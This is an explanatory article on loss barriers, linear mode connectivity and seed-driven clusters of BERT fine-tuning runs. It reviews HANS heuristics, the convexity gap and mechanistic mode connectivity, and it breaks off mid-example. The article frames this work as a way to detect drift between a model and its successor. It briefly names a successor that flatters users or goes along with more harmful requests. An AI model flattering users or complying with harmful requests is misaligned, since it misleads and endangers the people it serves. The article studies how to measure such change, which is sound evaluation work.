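# Clusters of generalization across training runs, linear mode connectivity, and the detection of drift

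## Training runs, loss barriers and the comparison of two models

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's outputs on example data. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words across a very large and mixed collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained weights further on a smaller set of examples to fit the model to one task or a certain way of behaving.

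Fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice on the same data produces two different models, because the examples arrive in a shuffled order and any layers that the developers have added start from random values. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists these as the two main sources of randomness for language models. A single number, the seed, determines the random choices. The recipe is everything that stays fixed: the starting weights, the data, the training procedure and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each step moves the weights. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces one trained model.

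Researchers have found that training runs of the same recipe can score almost identically on ordinary tests and still fall into a few groups that follow different rules on unfamiliar data. In some of these cases, a loss barrier also separates the groups, meaning that performance drops partway along the straight line between the weights of a model in one group and those of a model in another. This matters to anyone who replaces a model with a newer version and wants to know whether its values or dispositions have changed, because some change could have appeared even if only the seed had differed.

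### What the test score leaves open

Developers usually check a trained model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Such data are called in-distribution, and data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. For a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks, a phone call from a car is out-of-distribution.

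*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech recognition model with about two billion weights. The runs used the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings and differed only in the seed. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other, but on Common Voice, a separate collection of speech, they spread over 8.57 points. The model with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice. All the runs started from identical weights with no new random layers, so the seed could affect training only through the data order and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left 78% of the spread on the study's main measure, which concerned differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. The paper does not attribute all of this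 remaining spread to data order, because the graphics chips were not forced to do their calculations in a fixed order.

Text models can differ even more sharply. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT. Accuracy across the runs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% in-distribution, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on one kind of unfamiliar sentence pair.

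The usual explanation is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out in-distribution data. It compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, (5, 5) and (9, 1) both satisfy x + y = 10, so checking the sum can't distinguish them, but x − y is 0 for the first pair and 8 for the second. Similarly, training data constrain what a model does on data of the same kind, but where several rules fit those data equally well, something as arbitrary as the shuffling order can determine which rule the model learns.

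D'Amour and colleagues compared runs with equal held-out scores and found that they differed from each other on tests aimed at one particular requirement. They found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language tasks and health records. Choosing a run by its held-out score is therefore no safeguard, because the candidates all have the same score. This problem differs from the familiar one of bad training data, where one would expect every run to pick up the same defect. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may come to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training photographs.

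### The loss on the line between two models

Besides testing two models, one can compare their weights. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs on some data are bad and low when they are good. For fixed data, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be written as L(θ), where θ is the full list of weights. If a model had only two weights, one could draw L as a landscape in which each point on the map is a setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Real models have millions or billions of weights, too many to draw, but an experimenter can still move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and record the loss along the way.

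For two models θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ(a) = a·θ_A + (1 − a)·θ_B, with a between 0 and 1.

Each weight of the in-between model is a mixture of the two corresponding weights. At a = 1 the formula gives model A, at a = 0 model B, and at a = ½ the plain average of the two. Nobody trains these in-between models. The experimenter builds them by arithmetic and computes their loss. The height of the loss barrier is then

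max over a of { L(θ(a)) − [a·L(θ_A) + (1 − a)·L(θ_B)] }.

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one model to the other, and the barrier is the most that the actual loss rises above it. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the formula in this form and credits it to Entezari and colleagues.

A model with a single weight w can illustrate the loss barrier. Let the loss be L(w) = (w² − 1)², which has two minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, where the loss is zero. Suppose one run ends at −1 and another at 1. Along the line between them, the loss rises to about 0.56 at w = −0.5 and 1 at w = 0, then falls symmetrically back to zero. Since both ends have zero loss, the barrier is 1. Now suppose two runs end at 0.9 and 1.1, with losses of about 0.036 and 0.044. Between them the loss dips to zero and never rises above the straight line joining the two end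 losses, so the barrier is 0.

The toy curve is misleading because it has only one weight, so the only way from one minimum to the other is over the hump. With many weights there may be a way around, and experimenters have found curved paths of low loss between image networks that have a high barrier on the straight line between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses this distinction between curved and straight paths. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) leave curved paths aside, partly because such paths may connect most or all trained solutions, in which case we would learn very little from finding one between two networks.

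Papers also differ in how they define the barrier. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain mean of the two end losses instead of the straight-line average. The two definitions agree when both models have the same loss. But if the loss falls evenly from 0.4 to 0.2 along the line, the formula above gives no barrier and the plain mean gives one of 0.1. Some papers compute the loss on training data, others use held-out data, and some replace the loss with the error rate, so a barrier height is hard to interpret without these details.

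Two trained models are linearly mode connected if there is no loss barrier between them, up to a stated tolerance. A "mode" here is a solution that training reaches, a low region of the loss landscape. The tolerance is necessary because measured losses fluctuate a little, but it has no agreed value.

A basin is a region of weight space in which any two models can be joined by a straight line without a loss barrier. In the toy example, the regions around w = 1 and w = −1 are separate basins. Formal definitions vary. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, require the loss to be nearly flat within the region and to rise immediately outside it. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, require only that any weighted average of models from the region have a loss at most slightly above the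 same weighted average of their losses. They also warn that checking pairs is not enough, because three models can be connected along every side of the triangle they form and still have a barrier in the middle. A barrier between two models therefore shows that they are in different basins, but the absence of one shows that they share a basin only under further assumptions, which Kwok and colleagues state explicitly.

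### The view of 2020

Much of the early understanding of basins came from two studies of image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the random order of the data changes where training ends up. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. Then they measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies. They counted the pair as connected if the error rose by less than 2% above the mean of the two ends.

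When the copies separated at the very start, sharing nothing but their initial weights, only the smallest network had no barrier. For all the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. When the copies separated later, the barrier shrank and then vanished. For ResNet-20, a small image network, it vanished when the copies shared the first 3% of training. ResNet-50, a bigger network trained on the much larger ImageNet, needed about 20%.

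Frankle and colleagues tested on two networks whether their results arose only because copies that split late had less time to move apart. They trained the copies for the full length after the split, regardless of when it occurred, and the results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

Neyshabur and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new datasets, including chest X-rays, clip art and quick sketches. They generally found no loss barrier between the two resulting models, and some of the models in between did slightly better than either. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights did have barriers, even when both runs started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in weight space (a distance of 193 against 815 on a dataset of photographs) and shared more of their mistakes.

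The two results fit together if pretraining provides the long shared start that Frankle's copies needed. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes this connection for language models, noting that fine-tuned versions of one model share nearly all of their training and differ only in the last stretch. Many people therefore came to expect all fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model to lie in one basin. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues described this presumption as widely accepted, and a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), still puts it forward for current language models, on the grounds that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. The expectation matters for merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned versions into one model. The simplest method is a plain average, which works badly if it lands on a barrier.

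Neither of the two founding studies involved text, though, and Neyshabur and colleagues remarked that transfer to text tasks is different in character. Juneja and colleagues later found several basins among text classifiers fine-tuned from the same model. Kwok and colleagues now say that fine-tuned models generally, but not always, share a basin.

### Comparing a successor with its predecessor

Suppose a developer retires a model and trains a replacement. Drift is a change in a model's values or dispositions from one model to its successor; perhaps the new one goes along with more harmful requests, or flatters its users. To look for drift, the developer gives both models the same tests and compares the results. Some difference will nearly always turn up. The noise floor consists of the differences between models that retraining with an unchanged recipe produces by itself, and a difference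 has to stand out from it before anyone can put it down to the new data or the new procedure. (A change that comes from the seed can still be a real change. Users of a flattering model get flattered whatever the cause. The noise floor bears on whether the recipe is to blame.)

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they blamed disappointing benchmark scores on their training data and built five more training sets. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The customary error bar, about ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions, did not include this variation because it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test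 questions. From the spread between runs, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) reliably and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to run.

A noise floor applies only to one measurement on one training recipe. The same three Greek runs agreed completely on another property, the language of their reasoning, which was Greek in all three. For dispositions the floor can be high. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, could have a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. That was the most extreme case in the study, and some of the gap may come from randomness in how the model generates its answers. Still, a developer who saw that gap between two single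 runs would probably have reported a safety regression.

Ginjala and colleagues used the variation between their own training runs to set a threshold for comparing two systems. Their main measure was the gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Its standard deviation across six seeds was 0.108, and they concluded that two systems, each trained once, must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what a change of seed could produce. That threshold is 2.77 (1.96 × √2) standard deviations, the usual 95% limit for a normally distributed quantity, widened by √2 because both systems' results vary with the seed. They caution that a standard deviation estimated from six runs is good only to an order of magnitude and does not apply to other training sets.

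Such a rule also assumes that runs scatter around a single centre. The Greek scores hardly fit that assumption, since two are close together near 76 and the third is far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that a run occasionally fails, rather than that all runs vary evenly, though three runs are too few to tell.

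## The BERT experiments that tied loss barriers to heuristics

A hundred runs can show whether the outcomes of a recipe scatter around one centre or fall into groups. Juneja and colleagues studied 100 runs of one recipe and were the first to connect groups of runs with loss barriers, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. They used a version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, with about 110 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. BERT does not write text as a chatbot does. To make it sort text into categories, developers add a small new layer on top, the classifier head, which turns BERT's output into one of a few labels.

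### A hundred runs on one task

The 100 models came from McCoy and colleagues, who had fine-tuned BERT for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (labeled entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The models were trained on MNLI, a collection of such pairs from several genres of English. Each run went through the data three times, and the runs differed only in the starting values of the head and the order of the examples.

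Besides having similar overall scores, two runs gave the same label, on average, to 93.1% of the 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs. All 100 runs got 6,526 of these pairs right, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong, which is about a third of a typical run's errors. (Some of the 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset.) A developer who compared the models' individual answers as well as their scores would still have taken them for near copies of each other.

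### The HANS diagnostic set

A diagnostic set consists of test items built so that models following different rules give different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one for natural language inference and called it HANS. It targets three heuristics, which are shortcut rules that work on the training data and fail on some other data. Each heuristic consists in assuming that a premise implies certain sentences made from its own words:

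| Heuristic | Sentences assumed to follow | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from words in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

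For each heuristic, the HANS team wrote five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so a model can't reject "the doctor visited the lawyer" merely because it sounds odder than "the lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two answers, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

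The MNLI training data do little to discourage the shortcuts. The HANS team counted 2,158 training pairs on which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer and 261 on which it fails. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the shortcut for everything else. For the constituent heuristic, the counts were 1,004 and 58. This is an example of underspecification, because very few training examples distinguish the shortcut from real understanding of the sentence.

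On the HANS items where the shortcuts give the right answer, all 100 of the BERT runs scored at least 93%. Where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, accuracy was between 1% and 14% on the subsequence items, between 3% and 24% on the constituent items, and between 5% and 55% on the lexical overlap items, with a mean of 28% for lexical overlap. Most of the later work has concentrated on lexical overlap because the runs differ most there. Within this category, no run got more than 4% right when the premise was a passive sentence ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the hypothesis reversed the roles ("The senators helped the managers"). When the premise contained a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") and the hypothesis was "The doctors saw the manager", the runs scored from 4% to 76%.

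### Barriers between high-scoring and low-scoring runs

Juneja and colleagues first took the five runs with the highest accuracy on the lexical overlap items and the five with the lowest. They computed the loss on 512 randomly chosen held-out MNLI pairs, at steps of one tenth along the line between every two models. The loss rose to a barrier between a high-scoring and a low-scoring model, but not between two models from the same group. They used HANS only to pick the ten models. The barrier appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI data, where all ten do about equally well.

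A loss barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same thing. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the two networks may arrange them differently, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. Juneja and colleagues tried a method that searches for a rearrangement that aligns two networks. It left the neurons where they were, which suggests that the models' neurons already matched, as one would expect when all the models start from the same pretrained weights. The researchers acknowledge that the method may have missed a rearrangement.

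Curved paths also connect low-scoring and high-scoring models, and the MNLI loss stays nearly constant along them. The loss on the lexical overlap items peaks along these paths, whereas on the straight line the MNLI loss peaks. Evidently many models do well on MNLI and badly on HANS, but training still reaches some models that do better on HANS.

### The convexity gap

To go from ten selected runs to all 100, Juneja and colleagues needed a number for how badly each pair connects. The height of the loss barrier between the two ends is the obvious candidate, but they preferred the convexity gap, the largest loss barrier on any part of the line. If BH(θ₁, θ₂) is the barrier height between two points in weight space, the convexity gap between models A and B is

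CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(γ·θ_A + (1 − γ)·θ_B, β·θ_A + (1 − β)·θ_B), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

The numbers γ and β mark the two ends of a stretch of the line. One computes the barrier height for every possible stretch and keeps the largest. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is as follows:

| Position on the line | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

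Both ends have a loss of 0.40 and the highest point is 0.50, so the barrier height is 0.10. The stretch from ¼ to ¾ has losses of 0.30 and 0.35 at its ends, so the straight-line average halfway between them is 0.325. The actual loss there is 0.50, which is 0.175 higher. No other stretch gives a larger value, so the convexity gap is 0.175. In this example each model sits partway up the side of a valley, and the barrier height understates the hump between the two valleys because it is measured from where the models sit. The convexity gap can never be smaller than the barrier height, because the whole line is one of the stretches.

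Their definition of a basin allows a small excess loss, ε, and they prove that any two models in the same basin have a convexity gap of at most ε. Two models with a larger gap therefore can't share a basin for that ε.

### Spectral clustering

A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs, each with a measured convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues used these gaps as distances to divide the runs into two groups with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping items when only the distances between them are known. The method converts the distances into similarities, builds a matrix from them, and uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each run a position. Runs with small gaps between them tend to end up close together. A simpler algorithm then splits the runs into groups around central points.

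Juneja and colleagues also used the map to measure how strongly each run belongs to a cluster. They took the run's distance from one cluster's centre and subtracted its distance from the other's. A value near zero means the run lies close to the boundary. When they repeated the procedure with 256 MNLI pairs instead of 512, every run stayed in the same cluster. The interpolations for one set of 100 runs took 114 GPU-hours.

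An algorithm told to find two clusters will return two whether or not the data contain any, so the split alone proves little. The table of gaps gives some evidence that the groups are real, because it shows blocks of well-connected models when the runs are sorted by accuracy on the lexical overlap items. Further evidence is that the clusters perform differently on HANS, even though they were computed without any HANS data.

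### Results on three tasks

Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more tasks. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP, about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, often with a change of meaning (for example, "Can a crow outsmart a parrot?" and "Can a parrot outsmart a crow?"). They also fine-tuned 48 models on CoLA, where the model judges whether English sentences from the linguistics literature are acceptable. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. The out-of-distribution test for CoLA uses sentences from a different set of linguistics papers.

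| Training data | Runs | In-distribution, larger / smaller cluster | Out-of-distribution, larger / smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 (88 and 12) | accuracy 0.844 / 0.839 | HANS lexical overlap, accuracy 0.301 / 0.096 |
| QQP | 100 | F1 0.879 / 0.872 | PAWS-QQP, F1 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA | 48 (47 and 1) | MCC 0.601 / 0.600 | other linguistics papers, MCC 0.537 / 0.576 |

(F1 combines how many of the true duplicates a model finds with how many of its claimed duplicates are real. MCC is a correlation between the model's judgements and the correct ones, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

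MNLI gives the clearest result. The clusters differ by half a percentage point on ordinary test data and by about 20 points on the lexical overlap items. None of the 12 runs in the smaller cluster scored above roughly 16% on those items. Since 12 of the 100 runs landed in that cluster, the probability that a new run of the recipe would land there is between about 7% and 20%. If it is 12%, a developer who retrained five times would miss the cluster about half the time.

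Both clusters do badly on the rearranged questions in PAWS-QQP, and the smaller cluster scores only 0.012 lower. This difference is 2.4 standard deviations of the larger cluster because runs within a cluster hardly vary on this test, but the best run of the smaller cluster still comes close to the larger cluster's average.

CoLA provides even less evidence. A single run accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps, and it had the best out-of-distribution score of the 48. If connectivity and performance were unrelated, that run would still have had a 1 in 48 chance of scoring highest. The result is suggestive, but it rests on one model. Juneja and colleagues had also switched to a different training program for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers. On CoLA the rare outcome generalised better than the common one, so a small cluster is not always the defective one.

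### Syntax and bags of words

Juneja and colleagues interpret the two MNLI clusters as two strategies. In their reading, models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, so "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog" are the same. They describe the larger cluster as syntax-aware, which means its models take some account of sentence structure.

Part of their evidence comes from the constituent items, where the runs that do well tend to belong to the smaller cluster, even though that cluster does badly on lexical overlap. These runs also tend to do worse on MNLI itself. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that they avoid the constituent heuristic because they never learned to recognise grammatical units, and that other runs rely on it because they learned some syntax. They considered whether the clusters might differ in awareness of word position instead of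 syntax, but rejected this because the clusters predict performance on the subsequence items poorly.

The label "bag of words" can't be literally correct, however. The hypotheses in the constituent items also consist entirely of words from the premise, so a model that always applied the lexical overlap heuristic would fail every one of them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen noted that a model can adopt a broad heuristic and make exceptions for some narrower cases, and the models in the smaller cluster must be doing something like this.

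The detailed scores from the 100 runs also suggest that none of the models ignored word order completely. When the premise was a sentence like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and the hypothesis was its subordinate clause, "The senators ran", every run correctly rejected the hypothesis on at least 14% of items. When the hypothesis was instead the main clause of a similar premise, no run correctly rejected it on more than 3%. Telling the two clauses apart takes some information about word order, so it is safer to say that the smaller cluster uses sentence structure less.

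A general leaning towards one answer may also account for part of the variation. For each heuristic, Juneja and colleagues found that runs with higher accuracy on the items that violate it tended to have lower accuracy on the items that conform to it. This pattern would appear if some runs were more likely to answer "non-entailment" to every item. This leaning can't be the main explanation for the lexical overlap results, where accuracy varied by 50 points on one kind of item but only five points (93% to 98%) on the other.

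Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network these models diverge. From the same 100 runs, they took the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on the lexical overlap items, and built hybrids by feeding the lower layers of one model directly into the upper layers of another. Hybrids joined in the early layers lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. When the join came more than three quarters of the way up, hybrids of a high scorer and a low scorer lost significant accuracy, while hybrids of two models of the same kind still lost almost none. This version of BERT has twelve layers, so the difference lies mainly in the last three. A statistical comparison of the models' internal activity gave a similar result.

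This supports the view that the two kinds of model process sentences differently, using ordinary MNLI data. But Brown and colleagues compared only the models with the most extreme HANS scores, so their test does not show that the remaining 80 models divide as neatly. They describe sorting the runs by HANS score as essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity, which is too strong. The large cluster's scores have a mean of 0.301 and a standard deviation of 0.110, so unless their distribution is unusual, several of its 88 runs must score as low as runs in the small cluster.

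### Movement between clusters during training

Juneja and colleagues tested on QQP whether the low-scoring runs were just slower and would join the larger cluster with more training. They saved each model after 15,000 and 25,000 steps and at the end of training, after 34,110 steps. Some runs in the smaller cluster that were close to the boundary did move towards the larger one. Runs near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, which is why they describe the basins as traps. They suggest that one could predict early in training which heuristic a run will end up with.

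The first of these saved models comes 44% of the way through training, so the experiment shows that membership is fairly stable after that point but not when a run settles into a cluster. After a short warm-up, the training procedure also shrinks the step size steadily towards zero. Late in training, a run may stay in its cluster partly because its steps are too small to move it out. Testing this would require training the central runs further with larger steps and checking whether they still stay.

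### How much the clusters explain

Even models in the larger MNLI cluster do poorly on HANS. Their average accuracy on the lexical overlap items is 30%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The paper calls the high scorers "generalizing models", but the best of all 100 runs reached only 55%. Models in both clusters use the shortcut most of the time, but the clusters differ in how often.

The relationship between clusters and behaviour is also gradual. Juneja and colleagues note that models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like the models on the other side. Across all 100 runs, the correlation between a run's position relative to the two clusters and its accuracy on the lexical overlap items had a magnitude of 0.67. Position therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in accuracy between runs (0.67 squared), and most of the rest must be variation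 within the clusters.

A basin does not fix behaviour from one point to the next either. On the line between two low-scoring models, the HANS loss improved markedly towards the middle, so the basin contains models with a better HANS loss than the ones training found there. (Accuracy did not always follow the loss.)

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the low-scoring models were simply in sharper minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Researchers have long debated whether sharp minima go with poor generalisation. The correlation between the sharpness of a model's minimum and its accuracy on the lexical overlap items was only 0.24, so differences in sharpness do not explain the clusters.

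A more serious rival explanation is that the clusters separate better-trained models from worse-trained ones, and the HANS scores reflect that difference. The smaller MNLI cluster is also slightly worse at MNLI, and models that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on unfamiliar data. Juneja and colleagues answer that all 12 runs in the smaller cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the lexical overlap items, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. They add that the constituent scores run in the opposite direction from MNLI accuracy, and that the outlier on CoLA differs by 2.6 standard deviations out-of-distribution but hardly at all in-distribution.

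Other figures from the same paper favour the rival. These are the sizes of the correlations between a run's position relative to the clusters and its scores:

| Training data | With the in-distribution score | With the diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.737 | 0.674 |
| QQP | 0.859 | 0.642 |

On both tasks, the clusters predict the in-distribution score better than the diagnostic one. The cluster means are also farther apart on the in-distribution scores, with a distance of 2.5 standard deviations on MNLI against 1.86 on lexical overlap, and 7 on QQP against 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gaps and the in-distribution scores on the same held-out data, which could inflate the agreement between them. When they computed the gaps on the training data instead, the correlation with the lexical overlap scores was still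 0.695.

For QQP, general quality explains the clusters at least as well as any difference in strategy, and Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture what separates the two groups. For MNLI, the opposite trend on the constituent items is hard to explain by quality alone. Whichever explanation is right, a developer would have had trouble spotting the problem from ordinary scores. The MNLI clusters differed by half a point on these scores, less than half of the full range across the 100 runs, but by 20 points on HANS.

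It may be possible to find the clusters without measuring barriers. Juneja and colleagues repeated the clustering using the Euclidean distance between two models' weights, which doesn't require evaluating any models in between. On MNLI, the correlation with the lexical overlap scores was 0.60 for distance, compared with 0.67 for the convexity gap and 0.50 for barrier height. On QQP, they report 0.85 for distance and 0.64 for the convexity gap. They suggest that basins may force the models apart, and that the distance then matters most for which strategy a model follows.

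In an extreme version of this possibility, there would be no separate basins. All the models would lie around the edge of a single round hump, and the convexity gap between two of them would depend only on how far apart they were. Juneja and colleagues show, however, that the relation between distance and gap has a different slope for pairs within a cluster than for pairs from different clusters. They also say that there is no stark division between the two kinds of pair, so the evidence here for distinct basins is weaker than the word "traps" suggests.

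### Other models and another way of fine-tuning

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, the runs scored roughly 70% to 80% on the lexical overlap items, far above any BERT run, and formed no clear clusters. Yet the convexity gaps between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, so gaps of this size can exist without the runs forming clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may indicate that a model would benefit from more pretraining. That is plausible, but RoBERTa's pretraining also used a slightly different objective and different hyperparameters.

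Loss barriers also depend on model size. In an appendix to the conference version, Juneja and colleagues compared four sizes of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. In the smallest, barriers separated all kinds of pairs, including models with similar HANS scores. In the largest, there were no barriers, even between the highest and lowest scorers. Clusters can appear only when some pairs connect and others do not, and the BERT version used for the main result is between these two extremes. If McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned the largest BERT, Juneja and colleagues would probably have found a single basin.

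The last test changed the fine-tuning procedure. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a randomly initialized classifier head together with the rest of the network from the first step, so BERT's own weights first adjust to a head that is still meaningless. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proposed training the head alone first, with the pretrained weights frozen, and then training everything together. In its tests on image datasets, this method matched or beat both ordinary fine-tuning and training the head alone on all ten out-of-distribution datasets, averaging 68.9% accuracy on them.

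Training only the head, with BERT frozen, is a convex problem, so the loss has no separate valleys. Runs with different random heads therefore reach about the same solution before the rest of the network starts training. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in this way, the convexity gaps shrank greatly and the strong clustering disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. This suggests that the head's random starting values cause much of the clustering in this recipe. They can't be the only possible source of barriers, because the CoLA runs all started from the same head and one still ended up separate from the rest.

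Under the head-first method, the barriers between runs mostly disappeared, but the distribution of accuracy on the lexical overlap items shifted only slightly. The runs still differed widely in how often the shortcut led them to a wrong answer.

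## What a loss barrier says about behaviour, and what it does not

The head-first BERT runs show that two models can be linearly connected without behaving alike. A barrier could still reliably indicate different behaviour. If so, a developer who found a barrier between an old model and its replacement would know that the two follow different rules, even without a diagnostic set that reveals the difference.

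### Barriers and mechanisms in image classifiers

Around the same time as the BERT work, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that a barrier between two models implies that they use different mechanisms. They define mechanisms through interventions, each of which changes one attribute of an image, such as the object's shape or the background, and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss stays the same, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. Suppose one model recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. They may give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but putting the cows on a beach raises only the second model's loss, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

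This definition ignores the size of an effect. If the beach lowers one model's accuracy by 2 points and another's by 40, the two models count as similar because neither is invariant. The two BERT clusters may also count as similar, since both get most of the lexical overlap items wrong. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless cite the BERT results as support for their claim.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and added a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class. The position of a box is easier to learn than the look of a cat or a plane, so networks trained on these images relied on it. The test images had four versions: with the box in the right place, without a box, with the box in a random place, and with the right box on a photograph of something else. A network trained without boxes was equally accurate wherever the box was, while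 a network trained with boxes was substantially less accurate when the position was random. There was a loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks.

That comparison shows that a barrier can separate networks with different mechanisms, which is the converse of the claim. In a better test, Lubana and colleagues took networks that had learned to use the boxes, fine-tuned them on images without boxes, and compared each network before and after. With small or medium steps, the two versions usually stayed linearly connected on images with boxes, and both still relied on the boxes. With large steps, a barrier appeared, and the fine-tuned version no longer relied on the boxes. A barrier also appeared, even with small steps, if the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Such a network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change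 its mechanism.

Barriers and changed mechanisms went together in these comparisons, but in each one the new training data discouraged the network from using the boxes. Retraining with only a new seed does not do this, and the BERT results for that case support the claim less well, because in the smallest BERT, barriers separated even models with similar HANS scores. Those models may differ in some other way, and since no list of interventions covers every possible difference, the claim is hard to refute.

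The study's abstract presents the claim as demonstrated, but in the body Lubana and colleagues call it a conjecture, restrict it to barriers that remain after allowing for the symmetries of the network, and prove it only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Their argument depends on which neurons are active. A neuron in this network is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it outputs zero. Suppose two such networks fit the data perfectly and the same neurons are active in both on every input. The average of two positive sums is positive, so those neurons are also active in every in-between model. The output of each in-between model is then a weighted average of two correct outputs, so there is no barrier. A barrier between two such networks that fit the data perfectly therefore means that different neurons are active in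 them on some inputs. To link this difference in neurons to a difference in the attributes the networks use, Lubana and colleagues rely on the tendency of trained networks to use only the simplest attribute that predicts the label.

### Reordering the neurons

It is essential to consider only barriers that remain after accounting for the network's symmetries, because a difference in the order of the neurons can by itself produce a high barrier. A network with two hidden neurons, whose task is to return its input x unchanged, is enough to show this. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by its outgoing weight. The network then adds the two neurons' outputs.

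| Network | Neuron 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Neuron 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

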